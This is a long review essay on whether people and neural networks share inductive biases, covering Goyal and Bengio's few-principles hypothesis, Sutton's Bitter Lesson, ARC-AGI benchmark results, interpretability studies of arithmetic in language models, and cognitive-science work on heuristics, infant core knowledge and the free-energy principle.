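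The researchers partly built in this match by choosing meta-training tasks that reward an organised order. The results with two language models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are better evidence because nobody had trained them for this task. Both placed new combinations well from the nine examples, did better when the examples came in blocks and did poorly on a rotated grid. The preference for blocks may come from their training text, since writers tend to put related things together. But people wrote that text, so the preference may have started with the structure of the human brain. The researchers leave this question open.

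The account also explains why learning quickly can lead to remembering less. When Russin and colleagues randomly blocked the network's attention to some of the earlier examples, it learned more slowly and made more errors. Because those errors had changed its weights, it later remembered more of the items when its input contained no examples. Earlier studies found the same trade-off in people, who learned more slowly but retained more when their working memory was overloaded. One mechanism thus accounts for findings about order, recombination and memory that psychologists have usually explained with two separate learning systems.

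### "The Bitter Lesson"

These experiments used small networks and invented tasks. Goyal and Bengio made a broader claim about the most capable systems, writing that more data and computing power are "important but insufficient without additional inductive biases".

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, had taken the opposite view in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. The program that defeated the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Twenty years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, sounds and the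 vocal tract. In his account, building in knowledge helped at first in each case but later held progress back.

Sutton wanted researchers to build in only general methods for finding structure, namely search and learning, and to stop building in simple ideas about space, objects, agents or symmetries. He did not ask for a learner without any biases, which could not generalise. Goyal and Bengio's proposals fall between general methods and built-in ideas about the world. A preference for sparse dependencies contains no knowledge of chess or phonetics, but a network divided into objects, agents and their properties builds in the sort of ideas Sutton wanted to leave out.

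Sutton agrees with Goyal and Bengio more than their slogans suggest. Goyal and Bengio describe built-in structure as training data in disguise, and they concede that a prior's flaws show most with large datasets. Suppose a network has an error rate of 100/*n* after *n* examples, and a suitable bias is worth ten times as much data, which lowers the error rate to 10/*n*. With 1,000 examples, the bias cuts the error rate from 10% to 1%. With a million, it cuts it from 0.01% to 0.001%, a difference hardly anyone would notice. In this example, Sutton is right about what happens as data grow, and Goyal and Bengio are right that the bias saves data at every size.

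They disagree about cases that more data of the same kind never cover, such as "jump twice" in SCAN. On the strongest reading, Goyal and Bengio claim that engineers have to design additional biases into the network for it to handle such cases. On a weaker reading, they claim only that the bias has to come from somewhere, possibly from the training tasks. Their definition allows this, because they count training methods among the ways to give a network a bias. The weaker claim is nearly certain, given the no-free-lunch theorems, while the stronger one can be tested.

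### Scores on unfamiliar puzzles

The ARC-AGI tests come close to the situation Goyal and Bengio had in mind, in which a learner faces a new task with few examples. François Chollet devised the first test in 2019, and the organisation ARC Prize maintains the series. Do and colleagues took the 75 puzzles in their study from this first test. The puzzles draw on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, basic ideas such as objects and counting that people have from early childhood.

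ARC-AGI-2 has harder grid puzzles of the same kind. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten untrained people tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the goal. They are scored on how few actions they need compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1% in March 2026.

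Hand-chosen structure has a mixed record on these puzzles. Do and colleagues built into a network the assumption that each tile interacts with its neighbours. It solved 9 of their 75 puzzles, and those 9 all had local rules such as shifting or reflecting a shape. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a system based on those three principles, with no neural network and an overall design inspired by global workspace theory. It looks for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition with 24%, it reached 31.53%. A few built-in principles can evidently be useful with almost no data or computing power.

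Large trained models then far exceeded these scores. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified, scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's running table, *Results*, gives the later scores for ARC-AGI-2 and for ARC-AGI-3 with the developers' own memory settings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November scores for the standard setup in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

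| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, developer's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes. With the developer's settings, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the system condenses long conversations. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a threefold gain for an earlier model from the same two changes. The network's weights are the same in both setups, so a gap of about 30 points comes from the memory around the network. Engineers designed that memory, so not everything in these systems comes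 from training.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize compared GPT-6 Astra with about 500 members of the public. With the developer's settings, the model needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after launch, so the finer details should be treated with some caution.

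The model's notes describe a game in terms of objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans, in a shorthand it invented while playing. One note recorded the turn number, the player's location, the direction it faced, and that it was carrying nothing. This short list of high-level variables is much like the conscious state in Bengio's proposal, which makes the notes relevant to the few-principles hypothesis. But the notes show how the model writes about a game, not necessarily how it computes its moves, and human programmers whose work is in the training text write similar notes.

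Smaller systems have also made rapid progress. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition, which requires programs to run offline, scored 91.25% on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from about 24% a year earlier. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system based on an openly available language model that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3. While playing a game, the system keeps its weights fixed, tests guesses about the rules with a few actions at a time, and records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files.

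Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result, which came from many design and training choices. This resembles Minsky's remark that the trick is that there is no trick. But many of the choices concern how to fit a large model onto limited hardware, and a learner based on a few principles might still need a lot of engineering to work.

These results count heavily against the strong reading of Goyal and Bengio's claim. The puzzles are new to the models, come with few examples and require known ideas in new combinations. The claim could still hold if the models had trained on many similar games. They would then be like Lake and Baroni's network, which handled new languages of a familiar kind but failed on other kinds. The companies don't publish their training data in full, so outsiders cannot rule this out. ARC Prize itself cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite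 goals, unlike much of the real world.

### A hierarchy that made little difference

In 2025, the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a brain-inspired network with 27 million parameters that has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. Sapient reported a score of 41% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, a high score for so small a network, and credited the brain-like hierarchy. ARC Prize tested the model on hidden puzzles and reported in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* that it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2.

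ARC Prize changed one part of the model at a time to find out which parts mattered. Replacing the two modules with an untuned ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about five percentage points. Part of that difference may be because the hierarchical model used more computing power.

The model also feeds its answer back into itself and revises it several times before it stops, and this part of the design mattered much more. Going from no revision to one raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes scored twice as high as one. The benefit came mostly from training with revisions. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both used only one pass during testing.

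The model also learned little that carried over from one puzzle to another, and most of its ability came from training on the particular puzzles it would face. When the researchers trained it only on the example grids of those 400 puzzles, without 560 others, its score on the public set fell from 41% to 31%. It identifies each puzzle by a number it has seen in training, so it cannot attempt a new one without further training.

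Later work supports the same conclusion. A recursive network with only 7 million parameters and no division into two modules, which won the top paper prize in ARC Prize's 2025 competition, scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports about the same score for a small plain transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half. Ren and Liu (2026) found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that the hierarchical model can fail on a puzzle with a single unknown cell. The model's design assumes that it will settle on an answer and stay there, and they trace the failure to its not doing so.

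One unsuccessful hierarchy is weak evidence against the biases Goyal and Bengio proposed, which do not include a split between slow and fast modules. It is a good example of how easily people can credit a model's resemblance to the brain for results that have another cause. Repeated revision is also built-in structure, but it is very general and uses extra computing power, as Sutton recommended.

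### Learned principles and unpublished designs

The success of large models weakens the few-principles hypothesis as a claim about design, because engineers apparently did not need to divide a network into causal variables and mechanisms before it could recombine what it had learned. Training may still have produced such principles, as it produced the J-space. That would strengthen the hypothesis as an explanation, because networks would then resemble people in ways that engineers had not copied from people.

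The leading models may have additional built-in biases. Their developers publish little about the architectures, so a design could borrow from Goyal and Bengio's list without outsiders knowing. Open models allow a partial check. The one in Frieder's system is a mixture of experts and uses a form of attention that consults only part of the earlier text. Both features limit which parts of the network interact, much as modules and sparse dependencies would, although designers adopt them mainly to save computation. Even a plain transformer has attention, which Goyal and Bengio list among the biases already in use.

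Comparing networks at several training-set sizes could separate these possibilities, which a single high score cannot do. Researchers would train two networks that differ only in one proposed bias on increasing amounts of data, with equal computing power, and test both on combinations that neither has seen. If the plain network caught up after ten or a hundred times as much data, the bias would be a substitute for more training data. If the plain network stopped improving while the other continued, Goyal and Bengio's strong claim would hold for that bias. Both networks would need the same training tasks, and those tasks would have to be open to inspection, because changing only the tasks took Lake and Baroni's transformer from failing almost every "jump" test to passing almost all of them.

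## Evidence against a shared explanation

A model that solves unfamiliar puzzles might be using a few general principles or thousands of narrow rules, and its score is consistent with either. To tell which, researchers have to look at how the model works. Arithmetic suits this because its general methods are familiar. For example, a child who has learned to carry can add numbers of any length.

### Sums by rules of thumb

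In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues tested whether four language models use a general method for arithmetic. They gave each model problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". In Meta's Llama 3 8B, the components that mattered most accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce the right answers.

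Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or falls within some range. No single neuron can single out 158 as the answer, but several together can. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers between 150 and 180, another those of numbers ending in 8, and a third those of numbers below 165. The first two both raise 158, 168 and 178, but only 158 is raised by all three.

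Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the most important neurons to such patterns. Switching off the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. They also examined another model at different stages of its training and found that the rules built up gradually. Switching off 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so the rules had not replaced an earlier general method.

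The researchers chose the categories of rule by eye, and they acknowledge that a model may use abstractions that people would not recognise. These models also represent each number up to several hundred as a single token, so they have no separate digits to carry. However, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that the neurons in three Llama 3 models largely keep the same rules whether a problem appears in symbols, words or code.

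Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something much closer to a method in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two of the same models, and in Llama 3.1 8B. The models store a number *a* partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on four dials, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. For a dial with period *T*, the position consists of the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/*T*. To add two numbers, the model turns each dial by both amounts, which a school identity makes possible:

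$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T}=\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\cos\frac{2\pi b}{T}-\sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\sin\frac{2\pi b}{T}$$

For 37 + 45, the dial with ten positions turns from 7 to 2, the answer's last digit, and the dial with a hundred positions points near 82. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's activity for a number with a reconstruction from the line and the dials, this restored the right answer 86% as strongly as putting back the full activity did. The reconstruction worked less well for division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation.

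The two findings may describe the same network. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 2 looks like a narrow rule on its own, but like part of a dial alongside its neighbours. Whether the model uses many rules or one method therefore depends partly on the level of description. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that a network can also mix the two.

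Adding long numbers is a harder test because it requires a procedure. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models to add numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became less accurate as the numbers grew longer. Depending on the model, 63% to 92% of the errors came from misaligning the two numbers, or from carrying when a column added up to 9 or failing to carry when it added up to 10. A tired person might make the same mistakes. But GPT-5 was also most accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, because it reads digits in groups of three, and people don't show this pattern.

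Newer models do far better at arithmetic. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten models 220 problems, with sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits, and let them write up to 32,768 tokens per problem. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every product right and made errors only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Rules about numbers below a thousand are not enough to multiply two 20-digit numbers, so these models probably combine small steps into a procedure.

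Each small step could still rely on rules of thumb. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could read the carry from the internal activity of the open model Olmo 3 7B. But swapping the part of the activity that seemed to hold the carry produced the expected answer in only 8 of 64 cases. Dalton sees no consensus on whether models reason abstractly or depend on heuristics, and suspects a mixture. Training can also affect whether a model develops an explicit carry. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small model trained only on multiplication did develop one when the format put a blank space before each digit of the answer.

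### Orbits without gravity

Accurate prediction also does not guarantee that a learner has found the principle behind the data. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shape of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained that shape with his law of gravitation, and the same law covered tides and falling apples.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits had learned Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it further on examples of the force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions of force in other systems. Five samples of solar systems gave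 five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which depends on only one of the masses and not on distance. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law all five times, so the examples contained enough information to identify the law.

A network trained on the board game Othello learned little beyond what its training task required. More than 99% of its preferred moves were legal, but when it adapted to new tasks, it tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves.

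In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to missing inductive biases. Vafa and colleagues had encoded each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so the network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring positions are close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, which kept small errors from growing. They also found that the network represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly when it could see 100 earlier positions, but represented the force better when it could see only two. Its score for the force was 0.999 out of 1 with two positions and about 0.9 with 100.

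This supports Goyal and Bengio's design claim, because a few general assumptions produced what a huge dataset had not. But the choice of two positions is less general than it looks. Liu and colleagues made it because they knew that Newton's law needs only the present and previous positions. The network with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately, so training for prediction alone would favor the Keplerian solution. Reading the force from a network's activity is also weaker evidence than showing that the network uses it in a new task, which Vafa and colleagues tested.

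People don't adopt Newton's laws from experience either, so the network's failure to do so makes it more like a person in this respect. In 1980 the psychologist Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube, and many drew a path that kept curving.

Tests on 2026 language models show that they have trouble setting familiar physics aside. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, described invented worlds in everyday language to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had to infer the rules and make predictions. The models succeeded in 6 of 15 runs in a world where force is proportional to speed, and in none of 15 in a world with unfamiliar laws in four domains. In the second world, they almost always predicted the right direction of change but often calculated its size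 from ordinary physics.

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested twelve models by letting them explore simulated rooms without telling them that the physics might be unusual. GPT-6 Astra identified the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of runs, and the other eleven never did. Telling Astra to look for a law and giving it a clue raised its rate to 28.6%. The task is hard for these models, but only human results from the same rooms could show whether people and models differ.

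### When ignoring information pays

Narrow rules in networks count against a shared explanation only if people work differently. Gigerenzer's research suggests that people often rely on narrow rules too. In 1996 he and Daniel Goldstein gave the name take-the-best to the rule of comparing two cities by the first clue that separates them. The rule orders the clues by validity, which is the proportion of correct answers among the pairs that a clue separates:

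$$v=\frac{\text{right}}{\text{right}+\text{wrong}}$$

Hosting a trade exhibition had a validity of 0.91, having a top-league football team 0.87, and being on the intercity railway 0.78. Suppose neither city has hosted an exhibition. City A has a top-league football team. City B has none, but it is on the railway, is a state capital and has a university. Take-the-best stops at the football clue and picks A, while a person who counted clues would pick B.

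In a later comparison across 20 real datasets, take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues per decision, while multiple regression, which weighs all the clues, used 7.7. Regression fitted the data it had seen slightly better (77% against 75%), but take-the-best was more accurate on new cases (71% against 68%) because regression had fitted some of the noise. People don't always use the rule, but Arndt Bröder found in experiments that more of them do when each clue costs money.

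These results do not necessarily favour a toolbox over general principles, because one principle with an adjustable setting can produce both the heuristic and its rival, much as one soft preference covers both straight lines and high-order polynomials. In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved that take-the-best is what Bayesian inference becomes when a certain prior grows infinitely strong. When the prior's strength falls to zero, the result is ordinary regression. In their simulations, priors of intermediate strength did better than either extreme.

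A second reply accounts for the cost of thinking. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call a strategy resource-rational if it gives the best balance between results and effort:

$$h^*=\arg\max_h\big(\text{expected benefit of }h-\text{expected cost of }h\big)$$

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point and each clue used subtracts 0.01. On the familiar data, take-the-best scores 0.75 − 0.024 = 0.726 and regression scores 0.77 − 0.077 = 0.693, so the less accurate strategy is the better choice. If each clue subtracts only 0.001, regression scores higher, 0.762 to 0.748. The account therefore makes a prediction only if someone measures the penalty per clue separately. Otherwise, a modeller can choose whichever penalty makes the observed behaviour optimal.

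If people and networks both balance accuracy against effort, they should often use different shortcuts, because a person has to recall clues one at a time, whereas a network usually receives them all at once. Differences in behaviour would then not rule out a shared principle, but similar errors would be weaker evidence for it.

### What a child hears and what a model reads

If people and neural networks shared their inductive biases, they should need roughly similar amounts of data. According to *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), a child hears roughly 10 million to 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times the upper end of that range.

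In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train language models on roughly as much language as a child receives. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 10 million and 100 million words for the standard tracks. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports scores for the 100-million-word limit. The stronger of its models learns how to divide words into pieces.

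| Test | Guessing | Standard GPT-2 design | Model that learns to divide words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence of a pair | 50.0% | 74.7% | 78.2% |
| Basic knowledge of the world | 50.0% | 54.4% | 55.4% |
| Which properties belong to which things | 50.0% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| Keeping track of objects as they move | 20.0% | 16.9% | 22.3% |

Trained on a child's quantity of text, these networks learned a good deal of grammar but very little about the world, while school-age children know a great deal about both. Using more child-oriented text has not closed the gap. The organisers raised its share from 39% to 70%, but *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites evidence that speech addressed to children does not consistently improve grammar learning in English, French or German. Changes to training have helped more. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*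 (2026), the 2025 winner among models trained on 10 million words adjusted which words it hid and predicted as training went on.

Word counts leave out most of a child's experience. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about two megabytes a second through the optic nerves. The total is about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, more than the text in a large training set. This comparison helps explain why a network trained only on text learns little about moving objects. It explains less about grammar, because blind children also learn to talk, with modest delays at most. Children also start with whatever they have inherited through evolution.

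### Objects, number and agents

Evolution may have given humans what the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls core knowledge, which the ARC-AGI puzzles draw on. Lake, Ullman and colleagues argue that children have early ideas about other minds as well as physical objects, and that machines will need equivalents.

Most of the evidence relies on infants looking longer at events they do not expect. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards towards a hidden box. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the box. In 1992 Karen Wynn placed a doll behind a screen, added a second while the infants watched, and then lowered the screen. Five-month-olds looked longer if only one doll was there. Infants' sense of larger numbers is approximate, and at six months they can tell 8 dots from 16 but not from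 12. In 1998 Amanda Woodward had infants watch a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, then swapped the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it took a new path to the same one, as if they had understood the hand's goal.

Some psychologists think that simpler features, such as how familiar a display looks, explain part of these results. Five months is also long enough to learn a lot. Animals provide better evidence because researchers can control everything the animals see. In 2011 Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara reported that newly hatched chicks looked for a hidden object behind a screen large enough to conceal it, although they had never seen one object hide another.

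A network starts with random weights and no comparable ideas, which seems to count against a shared explanation. The best reply is that general learning can produce some of these ideas. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues tested a network that had learned from ordinary videos by predicting missing parts in its own internal representation rather than in pixels. Impossible events, such as objects vanishing, violated its predictions. Even a version trained on one week's worth of video detected such events better than chance, while networks that predicted pixels did not. But in 2022 Luis Piloto and colleagues found that a network learned expectations like these from 28 hours of video when its designers had divided the scene into objects, and did much worse without that division.

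The two results show that core knowledge need not be encoded in the genes as a list of separate facts. Evolution could have supplied a suitable way of predicting, from which a chick could develop its expectations within days or hours. Neither result establishes how chicks actually acquire them.

### Cats with elephant skin

One of the clearest differences between people and networks was once in the visual clues they used to name objects. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that named one of the two, people chose the shape 96% of the time and a standard image classifier chose it 22% of the time.

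The difference has since become much smaller. Training the same classifier on pictures with scrambled surfaces raised the share of its decisions that followed shape to 81%. By 2023 a much larger network reached 87%, and classifiers built from image generators reached up to 99%. In 2024 Paul Gavrikov and colleagues found that changing only the wording of the question could move a model that handles both images and text from 49% to 72%. The preference for surfaces therefore depended on the particular network and its training data.

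Choosing the same clue does not guarantee making the same mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues compare mistakes picture by picture with a measure called error consistency:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the proportion of pictures that two viewers both get right or both get wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the proportion expected if their errors were unrelated. Two viewers who are each right 80% of the time should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 84%, *κ* is 0.5. In the 2020 study that introduced the measure, people agreed well with other people and networks with other networks, but agreement between people and networks was barely above chance. Later and larger models came closer to people, and the image generators were among the closest.

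This trend might mean that better learners converge on the same principles. It might also come from the training data, since the newer models learned from billions of captions that people wrote, and those captions name things by their shape. A model trained on human descriptions could acquire human preferences without the process that produced them in people.

### A principle that fits everything

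Each of these replies saves a shared principle by adding something, such as an intermediate prior, a cost of thinking or a richer stream of data. A principle that can absorb any result explains none of them. The free-energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston is a useful test because it aims to cover perception, action and learning at once. It holds that anything that stays alive must avoid surprising states, as a fish must avoid finding itself on land. A creature cannot compute surprise directly, so it reduces an upper bound on it, the free energy:

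$$F=-\ln p(o)+\sum_s q(s)\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(s\mid o)}$$

The first term is the surprise of an observation *o*. The second term, which is never negative, measures how far the creature's beliefs *q* about the hidden causes *s* are from the beliefs it should have after seeing *o*.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and the pavement is wet on 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. A wet pavement then has probability 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41 and surprise −ln 0.41 = 0.89. A creature that sees it and still puts the chance of rain at 30% has a free energy of 1.16, which is the surprise plus a penalty of 0.27 for the wrong estimate. If it raises its estimate to the correct 66%, the penalty disappears and the free energy falls to 0.89. It can also act, for example by moving somewhere dry. Free energy can also be rewritten as a penalty for complicated beliefs plus a penalty for failing to predict the data, which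 closely resembles description length.

A well-known objection to the free energy principle is that a creature that avoids surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston and his colleagues reply that surprise depends on what a creature expects, and that people do not expect to spend their lives in dark rooms. This answer is consistent, but it lets a modeller explain both someone who stays in and someone who goes out by giving them different expectations. Friston accepts that nobody can falsify the principle, and compares it to the principle of least action in physics.

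*Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) argues that researchers often choose the priors, likelihoods and loss functions of Bayesian models of the mind after seeing the data, and seldom check whether a simpler, non-Bayesian account would fit as well. For example, faint moving patterns usually look slower than vivid ones, and a prior belief that most things move slowly explains why. But at high speeds, faint patterns can look faster. A modeller can fit this result too by keeping the prior and changing the assumptions about how the senses respond.

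Griffiths, Chater and two colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis the same year that the Bayesian framework is a language for stating models, and that experiments can refute a particular model stated in it. David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation, from his book *Vision* (1982), supports this reply. Marr's example was a cash register. One can ask what it computes and why (addition, because the bill should not depend on the order of the items), what procedure it uses (perhaps adding digits from the right and carrying), and what machinery runs the procedure. A principle such as simplicity belongs to the first level, so it does not specify the procedure.

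On this view, bags of heuristics do not refute a general principle. Take-the-best can be a procedure for approximating inference under a strong prior, and neurons that respond to ranges and remainders can be a procedure for adding. But this defence makes a likeness between people and networks much less interesting, because a schoolchild and a calculator also agree at Marr's first level when both add. Several of Goyal and Bengio's proposals, including modules and a narrow workspace, are claims about procedure and machinery, so their supporters cannot use this defence when people and networks turn out to use different procedures.

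### What a fair test would look like

To avoid just-so stories, researchers have to state their predictions before they see the results. Some already do this for one kind of learner. Zhang locked a set of predictions before running models on invented physics. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* registered four hypotheses, their statistical tests and the full list of models to train, after a pilot study but before any further training. A test of a shared principle needs advance predictions that cover both people and networks.

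Researchers could test simplicity first, using Marty and colleagues' calculation of when a learner should give up a shortcut. They would invent some objects and several rules for sorting them, and choose one language for measuring the length of each rule. They would then publish predictions of the order in which a learner should adopt the rules, roughly how many examples each change should take, and which wrong answers to expect on new objects where the rules disagree. People and networks would learn from the same examples in the same order. The networks should have no earlier training on human text or labels.

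At least one rival theory should make different predictions for the same objects. It could be a learner that stores examples and judges by similarity, or the take-the-best heuristic applied to the objects' features. Since people don't make identical mistakes, a match with human errors should be judged against how consistent one person's errors are with another's.

The researchers should also predict what happens when resources are limited, such as when people must remember a list of digits while they learn, or when a network has fewer hidden units. If simplicity governs both learners, both should fall back on shorter rules, and their errors should change accordingly. The researchers could not change the language afterwards. If the predictions held only with one measure of simplicity for people and another for networks, each learner might still prefer simple rules, but the similarity between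 them would remain unexplained.
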